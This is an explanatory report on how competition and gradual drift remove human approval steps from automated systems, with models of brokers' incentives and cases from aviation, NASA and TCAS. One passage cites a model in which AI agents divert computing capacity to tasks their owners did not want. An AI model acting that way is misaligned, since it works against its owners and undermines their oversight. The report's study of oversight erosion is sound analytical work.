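# How competition removes human approval steps from automated systems: aviation, nuclear power, trading and AI agents in markets

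## What is a human approval step?

An approval step is a point at which an automated system must wait for a person to agree to a particular action before taking it. For example, trading software may fill in an order to sell shares but hold it until a trader presses a button. An airliner may stay at cruising height, with its descent already programmed, until a pilot enables the descent. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and securities trading built many approval steps into their systems. Some of these steps are gone, some are optional, and some remain only as a click that people make with little thought. Competition is one possible cause, because approval takes time and adds to wage costs, and a firm that waits for a person can lose business to one that does not. The same pressure may affect AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that take a series of actions, such as placing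 orders or paying bills, to reach a goal.

Under this deliberately narrow definition, a person must agree to the specific action before it happens. A trader who told her software last month to sell whenever the price drops below 40 has authorised such sales in general, but she has not approved the particular sale it makes this afternoon.

Three other arrangements resemble an approval step but work differently. In a veto window, the action goes ahead unless a person stops it within a limited time. With notification after the fact, a person learns of the action once it is done. Under general supervision, someone watches the system as a whole and may step in, but no individual action waits for their approval. The National Academies' *Supervisory Control Systems* describes supervisory jobs as carrying very high responsibility with very little to do, and the operator is needed only rarely and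 at unpredictable times.

The phrase "human in the loop" hides these differences. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, uses it only for applications that cannot complete any task without human operation or confirmation. It calls the human "on the loop" if the system normally runs by itself, and "out of the loop" if the system needs nobody even when errors occur. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses "human in the loop" much more broadly, for people who give feedback, validate output, make decisions or label data. In this broader sense, a firm can truthfully claim to have a human in the loop even if its system never waits for anyone before acting.

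### The levels of automation

The standard scale for ordering these arrangements comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of how people on the surface could direct remote undersea vehicles and mechanical arms with a computer's help. The scale has ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides and acts without human involvement. The table below follows the simplified wording that Sheridan published in 1992, as reprinted in *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003). It applies each level to an invented case in which a fund owns 50,000 shares in a company and the decision is whether to sell them now.

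| Level | What the computer does | What the trader sees and decides | What she can still undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | She studies the market, chooses the size and price, and enters the order | Everything until she sends it; after that, any part that has not yet found a buyer |
| 2 | Lists all the options | She sees every choice, from holding to selling the lot, and picks one | As at level 1 |
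| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | She picks from the short list and does not see the rest | As at level 1 |
| 4 | Suggests one option | She sees "sell 50,000 now" and enters the order herself or ignores the advice | As at level 1 |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if she approves | She sees a finished order and says yes or no | Everything until she says yes |
| 6 | Carries it out unless she objects in time | She sees the order and a countdown, and decides whether to stop it | Everything during the countdown; then only the unsold part |
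| 7 | Acts, then always informs her | She sees a report of the sale | The unsold part, if any; otherwise she can only buy shares back at the new price |
| 8 | Acts, and informs her only if she asks | She sees nothing unless she looks | As at level 7, but later, when the price may have moved further |
| 9 | Acts, and informs her only if its program selects the event | She sees the sales that the program selects | As at level 7, for those sales only |
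| 10 | Acts without regard to her | She sees nothing from the system | Nothing, until the sale turns up in some other record |

Levels 5, 6 and 7 matter most here. The step from 5 to 6 changes what happens when the trader doesn't respond. If she is at lunch, the shares stay unsold at level 5 and are sold at level 6. Either default can lose money, because the system may make a sale she didn't want or fail to sell while the price collapses. The step from 6 to 7 removes her last chance to intervene before the system acts, so she can only try to repair the result. How much she can repair depends more on the market than on the level. An order priced above what anyone will pay may sit for hours, so she can still cancel it when the level 7 report reaches her, but an order to sell at any price can finish before she starts reading the report.

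A veto window must be long enough for a person to use it. An attentive trader has a real choice during a thirty-second countdown but not during one that lasts a fiftieth of a second, even though both designs are formally classified as level 6. Whether a person can exercise the veto therefore depends on the decision window, the time available before an action comes too late to be useful or safe.

A well-known weakness of the scale is that it gives a whole system a single rating. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed in 2000 that designers should rate four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A trading system may collect prices and compute a recommendation with no human help but still require a person's approval before it sends the order. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) goes further and calls the one-dimensional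 scale "mind-limiting", since it implies that more automation must mean less human control. It puts automation and human control on separate axes instead, so that a design can aim for a lot of both. This is fair advice to designers, but the old scale is still useful for tracing what happened to a particular approval step, because removing that step is a move from level 5 to a higher level.

### Consent and exception

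Aviation has two terms for nearly the same boundary, management by consent and management by exception, which Billings (1991) distinguished in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a NASA technical memorandum. Under management by consent, the automation works towards the pilot's goals by itself but needs the pilot's agreement before it begins each new phase of flight or certain critical procedures. Under management by exception, it performs every action the flight requires unless the pilot intervenes. The first example of consent that Billings knew of in aircraft automation was the Airbus A320, which would not start a programmed descent from cruise until the pilot took an enabling action. The flight management systems of the day otherwise worked largely by exception and would fly an entire route as programmed unless the crew changed the goals.

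Consent in this sense covers a whole phase, including thousands of small control movements that no pilot approves individually. Similarly, in trading, a person can approve each order of 500 shares, or approve the sale of 50,000 shares over the day once and let the software divide it into orders. Both are approval steps, but a firm that moves from the first to the second has reduced a hundred human decisions to one, even though its rulebook still requires human approval. It is therefore always necessary to ask exactly what the person approved.

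Billings also noted that the idea of consent could be stretched to cover nearly everything. It could include, for example, the yaw dampers on older aircraft, which automatically steady the nose from side to side, because pilots can switch them off. In this report, being able to switch a function off counts as supervision. Yaw dampers don't run by consent under this definition because they act without waiting for a pilot's approval.

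He preferred consent to exception as a way of keeping pilots involved, provided the consent was informed. He thought researchers did not yet know how to keep it from becoming "perfunctory".

### What an approval step does

The most obvious purpose of a human approval step is to catch errors. A reviewer's catch rate is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer, human or machine, stops. A trader who stops six bad orders in ten has a catch rate of 60 per cent. This review is valuable because it happens while a mistake can still be corrected without harm. Mitchell and colleagues argue that someone has to judge an AI agent's actions while it runs, because nobody can list in advance all the sequences of actions it may take, and some of its mistakes are damaging or irreversible.

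An approval step also slows the system, which gives someone else time to notice a fault even when the approver misses it. A trader who needs thirty seconds per order can release at most 120 an hour. If faulty software produces ten thousand orders, 9,880 are still waiting after an hour. Even a trader who approves an order every two seconds without reading it releases only 1,800 in that time.

Human approval is also tied to responsibility. The FAA's *Automation*, a 2003 chapter of design guidance from the United States aviation regulator, argues that designers must keep the user in command because the user is responsible for the task and automation can fail. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, argue that control in turn helps establish responsibility. If a person can show that she exercised reasonable control at the critical stage, an investigator has a clear basis for deciding who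 answers for the harm. That basis is missing if people gave up control entirely. Liu and Xu draw on the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who hold that meaningful control requires a process that responds to reasons for and against an action. A clerk who would have approved any order fails this test even if her name is on the form, so the step assigns her blame without having given her control.

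The last function of an approval step is to keep the operator in practice. According to FAA guidance, people cannot sustain awareness of a system passively, and those who are less actively involved may respond more slowly in emergencies and lose knowledge and skill over time. Bainbridge (1983) noted the irony that a designer may want to eliminate the human operator as unreliable, yet still rely on her to take over in abnormal conditions. Regular approvals can keep her in touch with the work, but only if they matter. Billings observed that pilots resent and find ways around tasks whose sole purpose is to prove that they are still in the cockpit.

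### Three ways to lose one

Approval steps erode in three ways. One is removal, in which a designer or rule-maker deletes the step. For example, a clerk at a broker used to release each customer's order, but a new system sends orders straight to the exchange. Giving the clerk ten seconds to veto each order instead of requiring her approval is also a removal, because the order no longer waits for her approval.

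An opt-out leaves the step in place but lets the user or the firm switch it off. For example, a shopping agent may ask before every purchase but have a setting that stops it from asking. The same product then runs at level 5 for some customers and at level 7 for others, and its design documents alone do not show how many customers are in each group.

In nominal approval, a person still approves each action but no longer examines it. A supervisor might, for example, release three hundred orders in a morning without opening any of them. Mitchell and colleagues report a version of this among users of AI agents, which they call "approval fatigue". People who face repeated prompts stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Habit is one reason, discussed later. Nominal approval is the hardest form to detect from outside because its logs look the same as those of careful approval, whereas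 a removed step is visible in the system's design and an opt-out is visible in its settings.

Firms often replace or supplement an approval step with an automated check, a machine test that allows or blocks an action without asking a person. The check may impose a hard block, which the user cannot override, or a soft block, which is a warning the user can override. If a trader types 5,000,000 when she meant 50,000, a soft block warns her but lets her send the order anyway, while a hard block rejects it.

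Aircraft designers argued early about whether pilots should be able to override automated limits. Billings describes the F-16 fighter, whose control system prevented the pilot from manoeuvring beyond set limits, and the A320, which capped bank and pitch in normal operation. The MD-11 airliner also had protective limits, but its pilots could override them by applying extra force to the controls. Billings wrote that hard limits gave ultimate command to the designers instead of the pilots, who might need the aircraft's full capability in a rare emergency. FAA guidance recommends letting users override automation, but permits automation to overrule them when they do not have enough time to decide.

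A soft block is an approval step that appears only when a test fails. As with other approval steps, a person can click through it without reading it. Nobody can click through a hard block, but it stops only what its designers thought to test for.

### Why erosion need not mean less safety

The exception for short decision windows implies that human approval is sometimes the wrong safeguard. *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) gives the example of automatic ground collision avoidance, which it places at level 7. This system takes control of an aircraft if the pilot does not, so making it ask for permission first would defeat its purpose.

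Inagaki makes the same point with a crash. In 1995 a Boeing 757 was descending near Cali, Colombia, when a warning of terrain ahead sounded. The pilots began the escape manoeuvre but forgot to retract the speed brakes, panels that slow the aircraft, which they had extended earlier. Inagaki argues that the crash could have been prevented if the aircraft had retracted the brakes without asking them as soon as they applied full thrust, since hardly any situation calls for both together. The argument is persuasive for this case, but it is a judgement about what might have happened, and it covers only one narrow action that was almost certainly correct.

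By 1991 highly automated airliners with two pilots had flown for ten years, and Billings found that United States air transport accident rates had stayed level or fallen over that time. He also found a new class of accident that arose from the way crews and automation worked together. Because many changes affect accident rates, they cannot show the effect of removing any one approval step, but they do rule out the view that every transfer of work from crew to machine made flying more dangerous.

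Whether removing an approval step makes a system safer depends on which errors the person caught and what catches them now. If ten of a firm's thousand orders are harmful, and a trader would stop six of them while an automated check stops nine, replacing the trader with the check lets fewer harmful orders through and is faster. But counting errors can mislead, because the order the check misses may be of a kind no designer foresaw, and may be larger than the other nine combined. The trader also loses the practice they would need if the check failed.

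## When does it pay a firm to drop an approval step?

It pays a firm to keep an approval step as long as the losses the step prevents exceed the cost of making the system wait. The model below, made for this report, uses invented figures to show which quantities matter in that comparison. The figures are not estimates for any real firm.

Suppose a broker's software prepares orders and its staff approve them one at a time. Let p be the error rate (the share of proposed orders that would do harm), d the reviewer's catch rate, H the harm from one bad order that goes through, and s the share of that harm the broker bears. The rest of the harm is external loss, which falls on customers, trading partners or the public. For each order, the approval step is worth p × d × s × H to the broker. Its costs are the reviewer's time, the delay, and the good orders wrongly refused.

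### A worked example

Suppose one order in a thousand is harmful (p = 0.1%), the reviewer catches 60% of the harmful orders, and each one that gets through does £2,000 of harm, half of which the broker bears. The approval step then saves the broker £0.60 per order. A reviewer who is paid £40 an hour and spends thirty seconds on each order costs £0.33 per order. Delay adds £0.10 and wrong refusals add £0.05, bringing the total cost to £0.48. The broker keeps the step because it saves £0.12 more per order than it costs.

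Now a rival begins to execute orders without human approval. Some customers leave for the faster service, and the broker's cost of delay rises to £0.40 per order. (The section on stock trading gives measurements of how much speed is worth.) The approval step now costs the broker £0.78 per order and still saves it £0.60, so the broker drops the step. The reviewer was as good as before, and the step was preventing £1.20 of harm per order, half of which falls on other people.

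The broker loses the extra £0.30, but for the economy this is largely a transfer, because the rival now earns that profit. It is not entirely a transfer, because customers who switch get faster service, and in a fast market an order that arrives thirty seconds late may be worth much less to them. If the whole £0.30 is a transfer, the step costs society £0.48 and prevents £1.20 of harm, so competition has removed a safeguard that was worth having.

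A low catch rate reverses that conclusion. At d = 0.136 (sourced in the section on why people approve things they should stop), the step prevents only £0.27 of harm in total, less than the £0.48 it costs, so neither the broker nor anyone else gains from keeping it.

| Per order | First case | Faster rival | Low catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total harm prevented | £1.20 | £1.20 | £0.27 |
| Broker's share of that harm | £0.60 | £0.60 | £0.14 |
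| Cost of the step to the broker | £0.48 | £0.78 | £0.48 |
| Broker's gain from keeping the step | £0.12 | −£0.18 | −£0.35 |
| Society's gain, if business won by a rival is a pure transfer | £0.72 | £0.72 | −£0.21 |

(Amounts are rounded after the calculation.)

The result in the last column depends on the reviewer taking thirty seconds. If she catches just as little in three seconds, her time costs £0.03 and the delay perhaps £0.01. With the same £0.05 for wrong refusals, the total is about £0.09, less than the £0.14 the broker saves. A firm can therefore have good reason to keep a three-second approval that catches little, even before counting any advantage it gets from having an employee's name on the approval.

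Better software can also lead a broker to drop the step, even without competition. If it cuts the error rate to 0.05 per cent, the step saves the broker £0.30 and costs £0.48, so the broker drops it, even though it would have prevented £0.60 of harm in total. At the original error rate, the broker keeps the step as long as it bears at least about 40 per cent of the harm. Once the faster rival arrives, that threshold rises to about 65 per cent.

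### What the averages leave out

Firms can usually require approval for some orders and not others. With the other figures unchanged, a review pays for itself on orders that could do more than about £1,600 of harm before the rival arrives, and more than about £2,600 afterwards. Competition may therefore lead a firm to raise the threshold for approval rather than drop the step entirely, so that it stops reviewing orders between the two figures.

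A firm may also have reason to review some actions even when the expected harm from a typical action is less than the cost of reviewing it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) contains a conceptual model in which unreviewed errors spread into later actions. In the model, c is the cost of one review, h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β measures how strongly errors spread. If h is below c, the cheapest share of actions to leave unreviewed is (c − h) / (2βh), or all of them if the formula gives more than 1. With β at 1.5 and h at 0.3 of the review cost, that share is 78 per cent, so a person still reviews about a fifth of the actions. If errors did not spread, it would be cheapest to review none. The model is a synthesis of ideas and not an estimate, but it includes the spread of errors, which the broker's arithmetic leaves out by treating each order as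 independent.

Errors may also arrive in bunches. At a thousand orders a day, an error rate of 0.1 per cent could mean one bad order a day, or a thousand bad orders on one day in every thousand. An approver is likely to notice the second pattern after a few orders and stop the rest, so the step is worth more than its ordinary catch rate suggests. The broker may undervalue this protection, however, because a firm can lose no more than it has, so s tends to be smallest for the largest disasters. If a morning's bad orders do £50 million of harm and the broker has £5 million, it can bear at most a tenth of the harm.

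An automated check can reduce the benefit of human review below its cost. Suppose a check costing almost nothing stops nine in ten harmful orders before they reach the reviewer. The error rate among the orders she sees falls to 0.01 per cent. If she still catches 60 per cent of the remaining errors, she prevents £0.12 of harm per order at a cost of £0.48. Dropping the review then makes sense for society as well as for the broker, unless the errors that the check misses are unusually large.

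### Two firms, each with a reason to drop the step

Suppose now that the rival's behaviour is no longer fixed, and two identical brokers, A and B, choose at the same time whether to keep the step. If both keep it, neither loses customers to the other, and each is £0.12 per order better off than if both dropped it. If only one drops it, £0.30 of profit per order moves from the slower broker to the faster one. Each pair of figures in the table gives A's result and then B's, relative to the case in which both drop the step.

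| | B keeps the step | B drops the step |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the step** | £0.12, £0.12 | −£0.18, £0.30 |
| **A drops the step** | £0.30, −£0.18 | £0, £0 |

If B keeps the step, A earns £0.30 by dropping it and only £0.12 by keeping it. If B drops the step, A loses £0.18 by keeping it and breaks even by dropping it. A therefore does better by dropping the step whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both drop it and earn nothing, when each would have earned £0.12 if both had kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if both had chosen differently. Neither firm gets the £0.30, because once both are equally fast, neither takes customers from the other.

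The closest published model is about layoffs. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models identical firms that choose how many workers to replace with AI. Each firm keeps all the wages it saves, but laid-off workers spend less, and every firm in the sector shares the lost demand. With ten firms, each bears a tenth of the loss it causes. If integrating AI costs nothing, and replacing a worker saves a firm more than its own share of the loss but less than the total, every firm automates fully, although all would earn more if none did. A monopolist avoids this outcome because it bears the whole loss itself. No firm automates at all if the number of competitors is below a certain threshold.

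Their mechanism differs from the brokers' game, which depends on customers switching. In an extension where AI also raises output, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that each firm expects to win market share by automating more than its rivals, but these gains cancel when all firms do the same, leaving the damage they do to one another through lost demand. Dropping an approval step could similarly harm all brokers if one broker's error made customers distrust the others too. Each broker would then have less reason to be careful in a market with more firms.

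The two brokers face a dilemma only if the step is worth something to them when both have it, but less than the business a faster firm can take. If going faster would win just £0.05 per order, each broker does better to keep the step whatever the other does, so both keep it. This might happen where customers care little about a thirty-second delay.

The dilemma also disappears if the firms bear so little of the harm that neither wants the step. At s = 0.3, the step saves each broker £0.36 per order but costs £0.48, so both drop it, and customers and the public bear £0.84 of extra harm per order. Firms in a true dilemma might welcome a rule that binds them all, but firms that benefit from passing the harm on to others would have good reason to oppose it.

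Repeated dealing can also give firms a reason to keep the step. Suppose that the brokers play the same game every month, and that if one drops the step, the other will drop it from the next month onwards. The first to drop it earns £0.30 once and nothing later, while keeping it earns £0.12 every month. A broker therefore does better to keep the step if it values a pound next month at more than 60p today. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that no voluntary agreement would enforce itself, but the firms in their model choose only once. Repeated dealing also requires each firm to see what the other is doing, which is hard once approval has become a formality.

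Customers can also discipline firms. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) models customers who deal repeatedly with an agent whose checking effort they cannot observe. The agent keeps checking because the continuing relationship is worth more to it than the effort it would save by skipping checks. Competition pushes the price down until the relationship is just valuable enough to sustain checking. At any lower price, the agent would stop. Strong competition and careful checking can therefore coexist, but only if customers come back and can react to bad results.

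### The verification-budget model

The brokers' game treats approval as something a firm either has or lacks. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, ask how much a firm will spend on checking the work of AI agents. Their firm takes the amount of agent work as given and chooses the budget B that makes the following sum as small as possible:

C(B) + ℓ × (1 − τ) × (1 − sᵥ(B)) × Lₐ

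C(B) is what the firm spends on verification when it sets the budget at B. Lₐ is the amount of work it hands to agents. τ (tau) is alignment, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the agents' work matches what people intended, so 1 − τ is the misaligned part. sᵥ(B) is the share of the agents' work that the firm can afford to verify, and is unrelated to the s in the broker's model. ℓ is priced liability, the degree to which unverified risk costs the firm money through lawsuits, insurance, disclosure rules or a damaged reputation.

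The first part of the sum is the cost of checking, and the second is the expected liability for failures that nobody checked. If the best budget, B*, is above zero, an extra pound of checking at that budget saves one pound of liability. Catalini and colleagues write this condition as C′(B*) = ℓ × (1 − τ) × Lₐ × sᵥ′(B*), where the dashes mark the effect of a small increase in B. Because ℓ multiplies the whole right-hand side, halving ℓ halves what the firm saves by checking a little more. The last part of the old budget then costs more than it saves, so the firm cuts it. If ℓ is zero, checking saves the firm nothing, so the firm spends as little on it as possible.

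A firm spends less on checking its agents when it pays for less of the harm they do. Suppose a firm's agents would do £100,000 of harm if nobody checked them, and spending B thousand pounds lets the firm verify a share B / (B + 1) of their work. If the firm pays for all the harm (ℓ = 1), it minimises its total costs by spending £9,000, which leaves a tenth of the work unverified. If it pays for a quarter of the harm, it spends £4,000 and leaves a fifth unverified, so the expected harm doubles from £10,000 to £20,000. If it pays for a hundredth or less, it spends nothing on verification.

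The same condition also implies that firms spend more on verification when they deploy more agents, because more is at stake, and less when the agents are better aligned. The second result matches the case of the broker who dropped the approval step once the software made fewer errors.

Catalini and colleagues also explain why the cost of checking may rise. They set the cost of verifying a task at w × t / S, where w is the reviewer's wage, t is the time until the task's result is known, and S is the stock of human experience. People gain this experience partly by doing routine work, so if agents take over that work, S shrinks and each check costs more. In the broker's case, halving the reviewers' experience would double the cost of review from £0.33 to £0.67 per order, and the approval step would no longer pay for itself, even if liability and competition stayed the same. Firms can slow the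 loss of experience by giving staff simulated practice, but that also costs money.

The theory's equation does not include rival firms, so it leaves out the loss of customers that changed the broker's decision. Catalini and colleagues discuss competition separately, arguing that one firm's checking produces tools, precedents and knowledge that help other firms, so each has a reason to let the others pay for it. Buyers who cannot tell checked work from unchecked work may also choose whatever is cheapest. Nor does the equation include the share of errors a reviewer catches. It treats verified work as safe, so a reviewer who approved everything would count as a working check if the firm paid her wages. (The paper does discuss false confidence, but in connection with firms that use AI to verify AI.) Catalini and colleagues present this part of the theory as a sketch, with the full formal treatment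 still to come, and it has not been tested empirically.

Spending more on checks is not necessarily an improvement either. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents divert computing capacity to tasks the owners did not want. Owners can pay for verification that reduces the agents' incentive to do so. When all firms verify more, useful production expands and wages rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable and cancels part of the benefit. Pinter finds that extra verification alone does not necessarily raise human welfare, though a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can. The result applies only loosely to approval steps, because this kind of verification changes agents' general behavior and does not involve approving each action.

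### Losing a step without deciding to

All these models assume that somebody compares costs and benefits, or at least behaves as if they had. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes how a safeguard can disappear without such a comparison. He pictures an organisation's daily work as movement within a space bounded by bankruptcy, unbearable workload and unsafe operation. People constantly try small variations in how they do their jobs. Management pushes them away from bankruptcy by asking for lower costs, and they move away from unbearable workload by looking for easier methods. Both pressures push the work towards the safety boundary.

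This can happen without anyone noticing. Hazardous systems usually have several layers of defence, so weakening one has no immediate effect. How close a person is to danger depends on what people in other departments have done to the remaining layers, which she often cannot know. Rasmussen illustrates this with the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. He traces the accident to the combined effect of decisions that people in different parts of the system made in response to local demands, involving extra equipment on the ship, overloaded lorries, passenger numbers, time pressure and docking procedures, among other things. A firm can easily lose an approval step in this way, because each reviewer can assume that someone else's check will catch what she misses.

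Rasmussen attributes the drift to pressure for cost-effectiveness in a competitive environment, citing court reports on several disasters. One of these was Chernobyl, which belonged to a state monopoly, so market rivals cannot be the only source of such pressure. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift in a computer simulation, which shows that the forces he described are enough to produce it, but not that they caused any particular accident.

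*Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (Vaughan, 1998) describes more closely how people come to accept a danger they have seen. It summarises the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed in 1986 with seven astronauts on board. Vaughan used interviews and an archive of more than 200,000 documents to reconstruct almost ten years of decisions about the shuttle's solid rocket boosters. Boosters had often come back damaged. Each time, engineers first treated the damage as an increased risk, then analysed it, found a local cause, fixed it and declared the risk acceptable. Most flights had no such damage, so the incidents looked unrelated. Each decision widened the range of damage that counted as normal, and the next decision started from that wider range. Vaughan calls this the normalisation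 of deviance.

NASA had an approval step throughout. Before each flight, reviewers at several levels formally examined the engineers' risk assessments and were expected to challenge them. Vaughan found that managers had followed the rules, and she concluded that the disaster was a mistake rather than misconduct. People did examine the evidence, but the standard they applied to it had changed. An approval step can therefore lose much of its protective value even when its staff work hard, follow every procedure and keep honest records.

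Cost still mattered. NASA had sold the shuttle to Congress as a vehicle that would largely pay for itself by carrying commercial satellites, and concern about the schedule discouraged engineers from halting flights for long tests. But Vaughan argues that this pressure worked at a "prerational level", by shaping what looked reasonable before anyone weighed the options. She contrasts this with the "amoral calculator", the manager who breaks a rule because the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. The Ford Pinto case is an example of such calculation, since company documents compared the cost of redesigning the car with the deaths that would follow if Ford left it unchanged. But she also cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct in public bodies that found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two. The proportion may be different for competing firms such as brokers or airlines.

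### Telling calculation from drift

Written calculations like Ford's are the most direct evidence that a firm made a deliberate choice. Their absence proves much less, because managers may not write them down and because competition can remove a step without any calculation. If some brokers drop a step by accident and then take customers from the rest, the step disappears from the market. The cost-benefit model can therefore correctly predict which steps disappear even if it misdescribes how managers made their decisions.

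The timing of a step's removal is more informative. If the model is right, firms should drop a step soon after its costs or benefits change, for example when a faster rival arrives, and they should drop the least valuable steps first. Drift would erode steps gradually, through small changes that each seemed harmless, often after a long period without accidents. It could affect valuable steps as well as worthless ones, especially where other defences hid the damage. It would also occur in monopolies, since people look for easier ways to work whether or not their employer has rivals. If a monopoly lost a step whose costs had not changed, that would be evidence against the model.

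Another test is how firms respond to greater liability. If they weigh costs against benefits when they drop approval steps, making them pay for more of the harm should bring steps back, or at least slow their removal. Under Vaughan's account, penalties do little to deter people who believe they are following the rules and that the risk is acceptable. Rasmussen puts more hope in showing people where the boundary of safe operation lies and letting them practise working near it. He thinks safety campaigns work only while someone keeps up the pressure, and that people tend to use up any extra safety margin designers give them.

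Both processes will often occur in the same case. A firm may drift into careless approvals, notice that its reviewers stop almost nothing, and then remove the step after a sound calculation. At d = 0.136, the broker's calculation favours removing the step, but it assumes the catch rate is fixed. Before calculating, a firm should ask why the catch rate is so low and what it would cost to raise it.

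## How did airliners come to act without the crew's approval?

Airliners are a useful test of these models because the firms that build and fly them compete hard, and because investigators publish long reports when something goes wrong. Three changes took decisions or checks away from people in the cockpit. Airlines removed the flight engineer, designers let aircraft steer away from some collisions by themselves, and Boeing gave the 737 MAX a function that moved part of the tail without a pilot's command. Manufacturers have also proposed a fourth change, which would leave one pilot at the controls for hours while the other sleeps. Competition was a strong motive for some of these changes and almost absent in others.

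### The third crew member

An airliner of the 1950s might carry a captain, a co-pilot, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator in its cockpit, according to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*. Better radios and navigation equipment made the navigator and radio operator unnecessary, but the flight engineer stayed, managing fuel, electricity, hydraulics and cabin pressure from a separate panel. Until 1965, US rules required a flight engineer on every airliner heavier than 80,000 pounds (about 36 tonnes). The FAA then replaced the weight limit with a workload test, so a manufacturer could ask for a crew of two if it showed that two people could handle the work.

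The flight engineer's salary added to the cost of each flight, which mattered more after 1978, when Congress let US airlines set their own fares and routes. The Air Line Pilots Association, the largest American pilots' union, had jobs to protect, and it also argued that the engineer watched for other aircraft, shared the work in an emergency and noticed the pilots' mistakes. When the union threatened a stoppage in 1981, President Reagan appointed a task force on crew size. In July the task force concluded that two pilots could safely fly the new generation of jets, including the Boeing 757 and 767, and that safety did not justify a third crew member. The union accepted this conclusion. Boeing had already begun to build 767s with an engineer's station, and it converted most of them to two-pilot cockpits before delivery.

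The airlines gave up a cross-check here, which is weaker than an approval step. A flight engineer could point out an error, but the captain could proceed without the engineer's agreement. In December 1978, a United Airlines DC-8 circled near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing-gear fault. The flight engineer remarked on the falling fuel, but the captain kept circling until the engines ran out. Ten people died in the crash. US accident investigators blamed the captain for not responding and the other two crew members for not pressing the point. If the captain had needed the engineer's agreement to keep circling, the engineer might have made him act on the warning, but no airline ever gave engineers that power.

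Machines took over most of the flight engineer's work, but not the habit of watching the pilots. Automatic controls now balance electrical loads and regulate cabin pressure, and central displays monitor the engines and systems and rank faults by urgency. On Airbus types, the display also lists what the pilots should do about each fault.

Even so, flying became safer. Billings found level or falling accident rates after a decade of two-pilot airliners, and the trend continued. In Airbus's yearly accident statistics, the generations of jets with electronic cockpit displays, nearly all of which fly with two pilots, have far fewer fatal accidents per flight than earlier generations. The Boeing 747-400, which entered service in 1989, did the same job as earlier 747s with two pilots and no flight engineer, and Boeing's figures show a lower rate of aircraft destroyed. But it also had better engines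 and terrain warnings. The data therefore rule out a large loss of safety from removing the engineer, but there could easily have been a small one.

Removing the flight engineer matches the case in the broker's model where an automated check leaves the reviewer too little to catch. But airlines could not simply drop the engineer and take customers from slower rivals, because a regulator had to approve each aircraft type and a union could ground fleets. Unlike in the model, somebody therefore had to examine the safety case before the change.

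### When there is no time to ask

An airliner under air traffic control may not leave its assigned altitude until a controller on the ground clears it. This is an approval step in the strict sense, and collision avoidance became an exception to it.

The equipment, known as TCAS, queries the radio transponders of nearby aircraft for their height and works out their distance and closing speed. It first gives a traffic advisory, which shows the pilots where to look. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. When both aircraft carry the equipment, the two sets coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". Designers assume that a pilot starts to respond within five seconds. Commercial rivalry played little part in Congress's 1987 decision to require TCAS on US airliners,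 which followed the 1986 collision of an airliner and a light aircraft over Cerritos, California.

For years, however, the rules were unclear about what a pilot should do if a controller's instructions conflicted with those from TCAS. On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev 154 and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 were converging at the same height near Überlingen, in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was covering two workstations, and some of his aids were off for maintenance. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. About seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the 757's crew to descend. The 757's pilots followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's pilots followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. They collided, killing all 71 people on board.

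German investigators blamed the controller's late instruction, the Tupolev crew's decision to fly against the advisory, and rules that were incomplete and partly contradictory. The problem was already known, because two Japan Airlines jets had nearly collided in January 2001 after one crew followed a controller against an advisory. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body for aviation standards, made it explicit that pilots must follow the advisory even if the controller has said otherwise.

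The case for having crews follow TCAS over a controller holds even if TCAS is no better than controllers at keeping aircraft apart. Coordinated advisories protect two aircraft only if both crews follow them, so a human veto that only one crew uses is worse than no veto. The controller at Überlingen also didn't know what the two TCAS sets had advised, and he had no time to find out.

After Überlingen the pilot still had to fly the manoeuvre, and some pilots reacted late, pulled too hard or went the wrong way. In 2009 Airbus introduced a function on the A380 that flies the manoeuvre automatically when the autopilot is on. The pilots can disconnect it, but the aircraft can now fly the manoeuvre without any action from them. *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) lists automatic responses to collision advisories among the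 functions that some aircraft already have. Others are an automatic descent when cabin pressure fails and, on some small aircraft, an automatic landing that a passenger can start with a button.

Automatic collision avoidance is limited near the ground. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided at about 300 feet near Washington, killing 67 people. The airliner's pilots received a traffic advisory but no instruction to climb or descend, because the system's designers had suppressed such instructions close to the ground, where a descent could itself be fatal. At that height, preventing a collision depended on the controller and the two crews.

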